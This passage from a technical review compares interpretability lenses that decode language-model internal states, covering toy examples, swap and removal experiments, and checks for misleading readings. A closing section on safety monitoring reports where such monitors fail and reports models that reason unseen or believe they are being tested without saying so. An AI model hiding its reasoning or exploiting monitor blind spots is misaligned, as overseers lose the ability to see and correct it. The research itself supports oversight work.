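which maps (0, 3) to (3, 0). The Jacobian lens gives A a probability of 0.998, just as the finished network does. Now suppose that something elsewhere in the text flips the sign of the first term in half of all contexts, so that the last layer adds either (h2, −h2) or (−h2, −h2). The derivative is [[1, 1], [0, 0]] in half of the contexts and [[1, −1], [0, 0]] in the others. Their average is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which maps (0, 3) to (0, 0), and the lens reads 0.50. In each context a linear map describes the last layer exactly, but no single map works for both.

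In a third version of Q, the last layer adds 3 to the first coordinate if h2 is positive, subtracts 3 if h2 is negative, and sets the second coordinate to 0. The outcome for (0, 3) is again (3, 0). But changing h2 slightly, from 3 to 3.1, doesn't change the outcome, so the derivative is again [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. The table gives each lens's probability for A at the state (0, 3), with the tuned lens fitted on both (0, 3) and (0, −3).

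| What Q's last layer does with h2 | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves it to the first coordinate | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Moves it with a sign set by context | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adds 3 or −3 according to its sign | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.50 |

### How a tuned lens finds answers early

In the first row, the tuned lens translates an answer that is in the state but not yet in output form. In the last row, the model still has to apply a nonlinear rule to h2 to get an answer, yet the tuned lens reads 0.998. The lens is trained on pairs of intermediate states and final predictions, and on these inputs h2 predicts the outcome perfectly. The lens can therefore learn what the model will compute in later layers, even though its training target is the model's own output.

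Nanda describes the difference in similar terms. Regression estimates the final state that tends to accompany the current one, including everything later layers usually derive from it. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny increase in what is already there. This leaves thresholds and other nonlinear steps where they were, so the derivative leaves out most of the later processing. The separation is a matter of degree, though. If a later layer computed its result smoothly, with a slope well away from zero, the derivative would include that computation too.

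On real prompts, the two lenses differ much as the toy example suggests. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer was "red" and the unstated intermediate step was "Mars". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" but gave fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the network. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through and never ranked "Mars" first.

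Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate results. The Jacobian lens recovered these results most reliably on every set, and the tuned lens did worst overall. When they measured how well each lens matched the model's next-token distribution, the tuned lens was best at every depth and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. A lens can therefore predict the model's output well but recover the intermediate results poorly.

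They also found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and that without the offset b_l, its readings were almost the same as the logit lens's. The offset is the same for every input, so the tuned lens's better predictions at these depths don't come from extracting more information from the state. This supports the suspicion that the common words Gupta and colleagues found at early layers of other models came from the lens, although their lenses were different and this result is for one model.

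### Swapping and removing lens directions

A readable list of words doesn't show that the model uses the directions behind them. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the state. Let v_s and v_t be the lens vectors for the original and the replacement token, and let V be the matrix with these two columns. The state's coordinates along them are c = V⁺h, where the pseudoinverse V⁺ allows for vectors that aren't perpendicular. The swap σ exchanges the two entries of c:

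h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

If h is 5v_s + v_t plus a remainder perpendicular to both, h′ is v_s + 5v_t plus the same remainder.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at all positions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step factual prompts, similar swaps made the corresponding answer the top prediction in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

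Swapping the intermediate result, "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, "8", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is good evidence that later layers use "spider" as an input to the next step. If the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer, for instance because the averaged derivative includes part of the lookup, the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

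The same vector can serve several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 question types involving countries, months, animals and numbers, similar swaps produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The swaps failed mostly where the original concept was weak in the lens, as it was for numbers. The model may represent those concepts along directions that don't match any token.

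To compare lens directions with the rest of the state, the researchers averaged states over prompts that imply an intermediate concept in different ways, which gave them a direction for each concept without using the lens. They split each direction into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping along the lens part changed the answer in 61% of cases, and swapping along the remainder changed it in 28%. When they held the concept's lens coordinates at their normal values, swapping along the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of cases, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the lens directions later on.

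The removal tests covered more of the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues removed the state's component along each of the ten most active lens vectors, at each position and over a range of layers. They spared the vectors for tokens that the intact model ranked among its top ten next words, so that any damage would come from losing hidden content and not from blocking the output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near-perfect to almost zero. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage, and most next-word predictions in ordinary text changed much less. On GSM8K, performance fell more when the model answered directly than when it wrote out its working, as we would expect if writing the steps down replaces holding them in the state.

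### What the middle layers hold

The Jacobian lens readings from Sonnet 4.5 fall into three bands:

| Share of depth | What the Jacobian lens shows |
|---|---|
| 0 to about 38% | Mostly noise |
| About 38% to 92% | Concepts that often appear neither in the input nor as the next token |
| Above about 92% | The next token |

Several statistics change at these boundaries. The lens's top tokens almost never match the model's next token in the early layers. The match rate rises slowly through the middle band and jumps in the last few layers. In the middle band, the same top token also tends to persist across neighbouring positions in the text, whereas next-word guesses would change at almost every position.

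In one test, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". After the token "ook" in "crookedly", the next token was "edly", but the lens showed "fruit", "thoughts" and "orange" in the middle layers and "edly" only in the final layers. When Opus 4.5 completed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. None of these intermediate readings looks like a rough version of the next token that later layers improve.

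The pattern also appears outside Anthropic's models. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, applied both lenses to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, then "legs" and "claws" at later layers. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

It is less clear what happens in the first third of the network. The early layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they may hold it in a form that an average derivative over so many later layers can't recover. An experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that the boundary is real. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions. In the early layers, the state changed in proportion to the mixture.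 From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The model settles on an interpretation at that depth, but the experiment doesn't show whether the earlier states contained readable content.

The middle band matters most for the idea of a draft answer. If the residual stream held only a draft, changing its readable content should change the next word. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens coordinates. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the swap changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both cases, but the continuation didn't depend on it.

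The experiments don't rule out a draft elsewhere in the state, because combinations of lens vectors explain at most 10% of the state's variance beyond what random directions would. The tuned lens also predicts the output better than the Jacobian lens at every depth. Its offset accounts for this in the early layers, but in later layers some of its success may come from a draft that the Jacobian lens misses.

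The method also favours content other than the next token. In a sequence of 128 tokens, there are 8,256 pairs of positions with t′ at or after t, and only 128 of them, or 1.6%, have t′ equal to t. Those pairs may have more influence than their number suggests, because skip connections directly link only them. The researchers report that their qualitative results hold when they use the current position alone, so the choice of positions probably doesn't create the middle band. But because of that choice, a low match with the next token in that band is weak evidence against prediction refinement.

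These results suggest that the stream carries several kinds of content at once. Some of it is intermediate results, which compositional computation needs and later layers may use and then replace. Some may be a draft of the next token that improves with depth. The swap tests contradict the claim that every readable word in the middle of the network is a provisional answer.

### Concepts longer than one token

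Single-token names remain a limitation of all three lenses. The Jacobian lens shows "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", because the model's vocabulary has no single token for either word. To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, they had a model write passages that end just before w would naturally appear, and averaged the states at the last position to get μ_w. The lens vector is

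t_w = (Σ + λI)^(−1) (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is a standard way to find the direction that best separates one group from the rest. If the states had a Gaussian distribution and determined the probability of w on their own, it would also equal the average derivative of that probability, apart from the effect of λ.

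The template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens got much worse as concepts grew longer. But the template lens sometimes showed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does, which the researchers attribute to the two lenses learning in similar ways. The template lens can name longer concepts because it uses states from moments when w is about to come next, but this brings back part of the draft assumption.

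### Letting a model do the reading

Another approach is to replace the fixed map with a language model. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced the method that Biran and colleagues used on two-hop questions, which inserts a state h from one prompt at layer l* and position i* of another:

h*_(l*, i*) ← f(h)

The remaining layers then process it as usual. The older lenses are special cases of this scheme. It is the logit lens if f changes nothing and l* is the last layer, and a tuned lens if f is a fitted affine map.

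For next-token predictions, the researchers inserted the state at the end of a prompt that repeats a few arbitrary tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again. This prompt makes the model more likely to output whatever the state represents. From layer 10 onwards in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this method matched the final prediction more often than the logit lens or a tuned lens did. All the methods did poorly in earlier layers. The researchers fitted this tuned lens to the final state by least squares, whereas Belrose and colleagues trained theirs differently.

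Patchscopes can also produce whole phrases, and the second prompt can be about something other than the next word. The researchers prompted Vicuna 13B to describe its own state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The descriptions were of a country in the United Kingdom at layers 1 and 2, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife at layer 5, and Diana herself at layer 6. This looks like refinement, but of the model's interpretation of its input rather than its prediction of the next token.

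Instead of a fixed linear map, Patchscopes require that the layers after l* can decode a state taken from elsewhere, and that the answer comes from that state rather than from those layers. The second condition often fails. In one test, GPT-J correctly named a company's chief executive in 47.8% of cases from the state at the company's name, compared with 5.0% for a trained classifier. But the prompt asked for the chief executive, so the model could have looked up the name after the state was inserted. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later layers can add information. They also counted a case as correct if any choice of target layer worked, which raises the success rate.

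The version of Q with a context-dependent sign shows how much our choice of second prompt matters. If we insert (0, 3) before the last layer, the network answers A with high confidence in a context with a positive sign, and B with high confidence in a context with a negative sign. Every fixed linear lens gives 0.50 here.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train models specifically to read states. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives a state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z of fewer than 500 tokens. A second copy, cut off at the layer under study, turns the description back into a vector R(z). Training minimises the average of

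‖h − R(z)‖²

so a description scores well if it contains enough information to rebuild the state. None of the four lens assumptions appears in this objective. The verbaliser can use any number of words, apply any nonlinear decoding and describe things unrelated to the next token.

However, the objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, and some early runs drifted into garbled text that still reconstructed the states well. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text that led up to each state. With this training alone, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the states' variance, and full training raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information is in their ordinary meaning, not in a hidden code. But the descriptions contain many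 false details about the text, such as invented quotations, though their broad themes are more reliable.

Editing one description gave some causal evidence. Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the verbaliser described this plan at the line break. The researchers changed the description's references from rabbits to mice, converted the original and edited descriptions back to vectors, and added the difference between them to the state. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

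This method assumes that the parts of the state that matter most are also large enough to affect the reconstruction error. The Jacobian lens experiments give a reason to doubt this, because directions with a small share of the variance had most of the influence on multi-step answers. A description that explains 80% of a state's variance could leave out all of those directions. The rabbit example suggests that descriptions don't always leave them out. Measuring the reconstruction error separately along the Jacobian lens directions would show how much of that content the descriptions keep.

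## When do lens readings mislead, and how can they be checked?

A vocabulary lens can miss content that affects the model's answer, or show words that come from the lens instead of the state. Experiments from 2026 show how both errors arise and which checks expose them.

### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared what the logit lens can decode with what an intervention can change. The interventions used function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its state. To build one for naming capitals, for example, Nadaf averaged the state at the last position over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without them:

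FV = E[h with examples] − E[h without examples]

Adding α·FV at one layer, with a suitable strength α, often makes the model do the task on a prompt that contains no examples.

The study tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for 72 combinations. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, its top ten tokens included the start of the answer more than 10% of the time. Both succeeded in 58 combinations, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one. With steering, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B named up to 88% of capitals correctly, but the lens found at most 5.6% of them.

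Nadaf then tried a tuned lens, which left 13 of 14 such cases unreadable. (The total is 14 instead of ten apparently because Nadaf scored one task differently.) But this lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so it couldn't have moved the toy network Q's answer from the second coordinate to the first. The result therefore rules out only the simplest mismatch between layers.

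Nadaf trained a stronger decoder, a small neural network, on the states. As a control, Nadaf trained a second copy on the same states with the answers shuffled among the inputs. For the colours of objects, the real decoder's top ten included the answer 82–88% of the time, but the shuffled copy's did so 88–99% of the time. The shuffled copy could score this high because the task has only about eight colours, which all fit in a top-ten list. The real decoder did find real information in five of the ten unreadable cases.

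The five remaining cases are weak evidence that the information is absent. Three are colour tasks, where this test can't detect the information. The decoder also failed on some answers that were readable. For capitals in the base version of Gemma 2, it scored 0% while the logit lens scored 93%.

Differences in scoring probably exaggerate the gap too. The main lens readings come from runs without steering and count only the first token of the answer, while steering counts as correct if the answer appears within about five tokens. Llama's 5.6% came from the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own output. It would be odd for the model to rank so few capitals among its ten most likely next tokens, so the test may have used the wrong version of a token, such as one without its leading space.

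The function vectors themselves give clearer evidence that a direction can strongly affect the output even if its decoded tokens make no sense. Some steered the model with more than 90% accuracy, yet the logit lens decoded them to fragments such as "deo" and "aber". They seem to encode an instruction that later layers carry out, rather than the answer itself.

### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

A replication posted to an online forum in September 2026 found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers it tested in GPT-2 small. It used 60 prompts and recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's top next token. With the logit lens, the token's median rank was 43 or better at every layer. With the Jacobian lens, it was in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two.

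The replication first fitted the lens on 30 sequences, while Anthropic's original study used 1,000. Refitting it on 150 sequences changed little. That sample is still small, but Anthropic got useful lenses from as few as ten sequences, so sample size may not be the main cause.

The choice of metric matters more. The Jacobian lens also matched the next-token distribution poorly in Anthropic's tests. Its advantage was in recovering hidden intermediate results, which the replication did not test. The replication scored the lenses on later words in the text, which is closer to the Jacobian lens's purpose, and the Jacobian lens did worse there too. But an intermediate result such as "spider" may never appear in the text. A fairer test would give a model two-step questions that it can answer and whose intermediate results are known.

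The replication also found that common tokens can score well on rank for reasons unrelated to the state. GPT-2's final normalisation rescales the state to γ ⊙ x and then adds a fixed vector β, so the scores are

W_U(γ ⊙ x + β) = W_U(γ ⊙ x) + W_U β

The last term is the same for every input. Its correlation with the logarithm of token frequency was 0.66, so it favours common tokens even if the state contains no information about the next one. Subtracting this term worsened the median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a random ordering would give a median rank of about 25,000, better than the Jacobian lens's. The logit lens still did better than the Jacobian lens at every layer, but much of its apparent success at the earliest layer came from token frequency.

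The same bias made the Jacobian lens look better than it was. In the replication, when only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries were kept, the lens beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers. But it gave only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas. The remaining entries belonged to two coordinates that are unusually large in GPT-2 regardless of the input.

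Some of the Jacobian lens's poor performance probably came from including early positions in its average. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence improved its average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients. Their J++ lens groups similar states, fits a matrix to each group and combines the matrices using learned weights. These weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, J++ recovered intermediate results more reliably than the original lens.

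### Lenses on looped models

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses to two looped models, Ouro 2.6B and Huginn, and to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model. They treated each repetition of a layer as a separate layer, which gives Ouro 192 layers with four loops and Huginn 68 with 16 loops. They also varied which later state the lens targets.

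The lens showed punctuation throughout Ouro's first three loops when the last layer was the target. When Wang and Reid used the end of each loop as the target instead, the lens showed meaningful words. For "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", it showed "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" from the second onwards.

Averaging explains part of the difference. In all three models, the derivatives for different prompts were similar over short distances but varied more over longer ones. They therefore increasingly cancelled when averaged, as they did in the version of Q whose last layer changed sign with the context.

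The lens can read a single concept correctly even when its overall agreement with the model is weak. At 39 layers from the target in Qwen, the lens's top token matched the model's output only 2% of the time, but "Italy" still ranked first on the riddle. A few directions evidently have similar effects across prompts even when most of the derivative cancels.

The reverse happened across Ouro's loop boundary. A matrix mapping the middle of the second loop to the middle of the third produced output with a cosine of 0.31–0.45 to the target state, compared with 0.19 in the Qwen case. But the "Italy" component in that output was about a tenth as large as in the target state and no longer stood out from control words. Lenses for the individual loops found "Italy" in both, so the concept was present but the matrix couldn't carry it from one loop to the other.

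Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which applies the output head (the final normalisation and unembedding) at the end of every loop. Each loop turns its content into a next-token prediction, and the next loop rebuilds the concept nonlinearly from that prediction. The direct evidence for this explanation comes from one riddle, but their interventions also support it. Swapping one intermediate concept for another in loops 2 to 4 changed the answer as expected in 38% of 192 trials, compared with 21% when the swap was made only in loop 2. When the loop 2 swap failed, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop but fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place.

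Huginn has no such boundary, but each lens worked only over about the last two loops before its target. Wang and Reid first used four targets spread across the network. The number of readable concepts seemed to grow with depth, but later loops were also closer to their targets than earlier ones. With a target at the end of every loop, this growth disappeared, so it had come from the spacing of the lenses. On one prompt, the count under the new setup stayed between 86 and 108 per loop through the middle of the network, then jumped to 343 in the coda.

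Training also affected where the logit lens worked. In Ouro, the lens's top token matched the next word 64–71% of the time at the ends of loops but only 1–7% in the middle of a loop. In Qwen, the match rate never exceeded 9% between layers 8 and 40. In Huginn, it stayed between 15% and 25% throughout the loops, although the training objective applies the output head only after the coda. Wang and Reid suggest that because Huginn trains with a random number of loops, its output head must work with states from many depths. This is plausible but untested, and the coda could instead translate those states for the output head. Readability at an intermediate layer may therefore reflect the training method, as it does in the early-exit models that Elhoushi and colleagues trained.

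### A checking procedure

These failures suggest a set of checks to run before treating a decoded word as part of the model's computation:

| Check | Comparison | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline | The same word's rank on unrelated prompts, and its score without the fixed term | A common word ranks highly whatever the state contains |
| Shuffled baseline | A trained decoder against a copy trained on shuffled answers | The decoder has learned only which answers are common |
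| Equal distance | Layers equally far from their lenses' targets | A word seems to appear late because earlier readings are weaker |
| Second lens | A lens that works in a different way | The result depends on the method of reading |
| Individual trajectories | The word's rank at each layer, for each prompt | A smooth average hides jumps or reversals |
| Intervention | Removing or swapping the decoded direction, against an unrelated direction | The word is readable but doesn't affect the answer |

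The frequency check should use words that are plausible in context. For the boot riddle, "France" is a better control than a random token, because any text about countries and currencies may raise both "France" and "Italy".

Comparing layers at equal distance from the lens's target matters in ordinary networks too. The usual Jacobian lens targets only the final layer, so later layers are closer to the target. If a concept becomes more readable with depth, the concept may have strengthened, or the lens may just have fewer layers to span. Fitting additional lenses to nearer targets can distinguish these explanations.

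Differences between two lenses' readings can be informative. For example, the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" before "red", while the tuned lens went straight to "red". But some differences come from the reading method alone. When Wang and Reid tested how many words from a list Qwen's internal state contained, ranking the tokens gave an average of 0.7, while rebuilding the state from a few lens directions gave 2.0.

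Interventions need to be tested at more than one size. Removing a single concept direction in Ouro's second loop left all 42 correct answers unchanged, which alone would suggest that the model didn't need that concept. But removing the ten directions that best described each state left only six answers correct, whereas removing ten random token directions left 37. The later loops could evidently rebuild one missing concept but not the wider content. Stronger interventions can also be less effective. Doubling the strength of the concept swap across loops 2 to 4 reduced its success rate from 38% to 7%.

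A word may be missing from a reading because the lens can't show it. The Jacobian lens uses a derivative averaged over many texts, so it is more likely to miss content whose direction rarely affected the output in those texts. If a direction usually affects the output, the lens can show it even on a prompt where the model doesn't use it. In Anthropic's tests, for example, "fruit" appeared while the model was copying an unrelated sentence. Wang and Reid's argument that the lens can't show content with no influence on the next token is therefore too strong.

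### One reading, checked

When Huginn runs for 16 loops on the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", the final-target lens ranks "Tokyo" first around loops 14 and 15. From this lens alone, we might conclude that the model reaches the answer near the end.

The equal-distance check contradicts this:

| Lens target | Loops where "Tokyo" ranks first |
|---|---|
| End of loop 4 | 2–3 |
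| End of loop 8 | 7 |
| End of loop 12 | 10–11 |
| Final state | 14–15 |

All four lenses read the same forward pass. "Tokyo" is available by the second or third loop, and its apparent position changes with the target. The lenses' agreement supports this, but they all use the same method. Lu and colleagues found that Huginn's logit lens and coda lens disagreed within each loop, so a reading from a different method would help.

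To rule out a general preference for "Tokyo", we could replace "sushi" with a dish from another country. Wang and Reid ran a similar test partway through the model's computation. They replaced the encoded prompt that Huginn reads in every loop with the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations. The old answer faded from the lens readings within about two loops and the new one came close to first place within about four, so the readings follow the content of the prompt.

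This experiment also shows that Huginn keeps recomputing its answer from the prompt, rather than computing it once and storing it. When Wang and Reid cut off the encoded prompt from loop 8 onwards, the median rank of the hidden answers on a set of eight prompts worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and then to about 40,000.

Finally, the decoded directions affect the output. Removing the answer's direction made Huginn fail all 28 questions it had previously answered correctly, while removing an unrelated word's direction changed nothing. For "Tokyo", the checks suggest that the answer forms early and that the model regenerates it in every loop, but they don't show that each loop brings the answer closer to its final form.

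### Attribution, early exit and layer contrast

Direct logit attribution divides a token's final logit among the components that wrote to the residual stream. It applies the readout to each component's update separately, using the scale of the final state. In the toy network Q, it assigns 0 to the first layer and all 3 units of A's logit to the last layer, although deleting the first layer destroys the answer. The method measures which components wrote the answer in a form the readout can read, but finding out which components the answer depends on requires interventions, such as deleting a layer.

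Cancellation makes it hard to count the components that matter to a prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, studied 18 models and found that contributions against the predicted token totaled a median of seven times the net contribution. If the positive contributions add up to 8 and the negative ones to −7, the net logit is 1 and the total activity, ignoring sign, is 15. A component that adds 0.5 then supplies half of the net but only a thirtieth of the total activity. Measuring shares against total activity gave thousands of important components per prediction, while measuring them against the net gave dozens.

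Oskin tested the smaller count in a 12-layer model. Keeping eight selected components active at a position and setting all the others there to zero still produced the same token. Eight random components never did so in 115 predictions. But a small set that can reproduce the answer may omit components that normally shape it, because a component that lowers a logit, such as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2, can also be important.

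Comparing components through the wrong readout can also hide a real connection. Oskin used the unembedding to score what one component writes, and the later layer's coordinates to score what a later component reads. The correlation between the scores was −0.02. Scoring both in the later layer's coordinates raised it to 0.28. A negative result from direct attribution may therefore be due to the coordinates used, even if the components are connected.

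Early exit, unlike concept detection, needs an intermediate prediction good enough to use as the output. A lens that finds "Italy" but matches the output 2% of the time is useless for stopping early. In Ouro, the top prediction after the third loop matches the final one for 92% of tokens, but the other 8% could include the ones that decide an answer, so any exit rule needs testing on complete answers. Ouro's trained exit gate, which doesn't use a lens, gives the four loops average stopping probabilities of 3%, 14%, 34% and 49%.

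DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, uses intermediate predictions to choose the next token. In its basic form, it favours tokens whose probability has risen since an earlier layer:

score(v) = log p_final(v) − log p_early(v)

The method assumes that later layers add factual knowledge, but an early reading may consist mostly of common words. If the probability of "the" rises from 0.06 in the early reading to 0.5 in the final one, and that of "Paris" rises from 0.0001 to 0.3, their scores are 2.1 and 8.0. "Paris" scores higher largely because it is a rarer word, whether or not it is correct.

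Ranade (*TRACE*, 2026) cites a test in which DoLa lowered Mistral 7B's score from 53.8 to 42.9 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers. Ranade also gives examples where a fixed contrast can't work. On a question about a birthplace, the correct answer, "Vestfold", was strongest in the earliest layers and weakened later, so subtracting an early prediction would penalise it further. On another question, the truthful answer led only in the middle layers.

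Ranade's own method chooses a correction for each question based on how its candidate answers change across layers. Accuracy rose in all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 12.3 percentage points. These tests provide the candidate answers, so they don't establish how well the method works when a model writes freely. The labels also need checking, because one example treats "yes" as the truthful answer to whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila. It counts the final layers' move away from "yes" as an error, but the final layers were right, since a gin and tonic is made with gin.

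### Safety monitoring

If a monitor relies on a vocabulary lens, a reading without suspicious words doesn't show that the model is behaving safely. Nadaf's function vectors changed behaviour even though their directions decoded to meaningless fragments. In Ouro, the Jacobian lens with a distant target missed content that nearer targets revealed. A suspicious word isn't proof of bad intent, because the model may be representing a danger in order to avoid it.

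Developers are nonetheless under growing pressure to monitor internal states, because reading a model's output becomes a weaker safeguard as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

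Tools that translate states into text aren't limited to single-token concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used theirs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The tool's descriptions can contain false details, but the team corroborated these findings with independent methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

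Monitors also have to beat simpler methods. A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* used a Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5 7B to detect when a model silently followed a hint. The detector scored 0.746 on new examples, against 0.690 for a method based on word counts, but this gain was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On controls without the hidden behaviour, the detector scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659). The commenter calls this chance, but if chance is 0.5 on this scale, the detector was responding to something other than the hidden behaviour.
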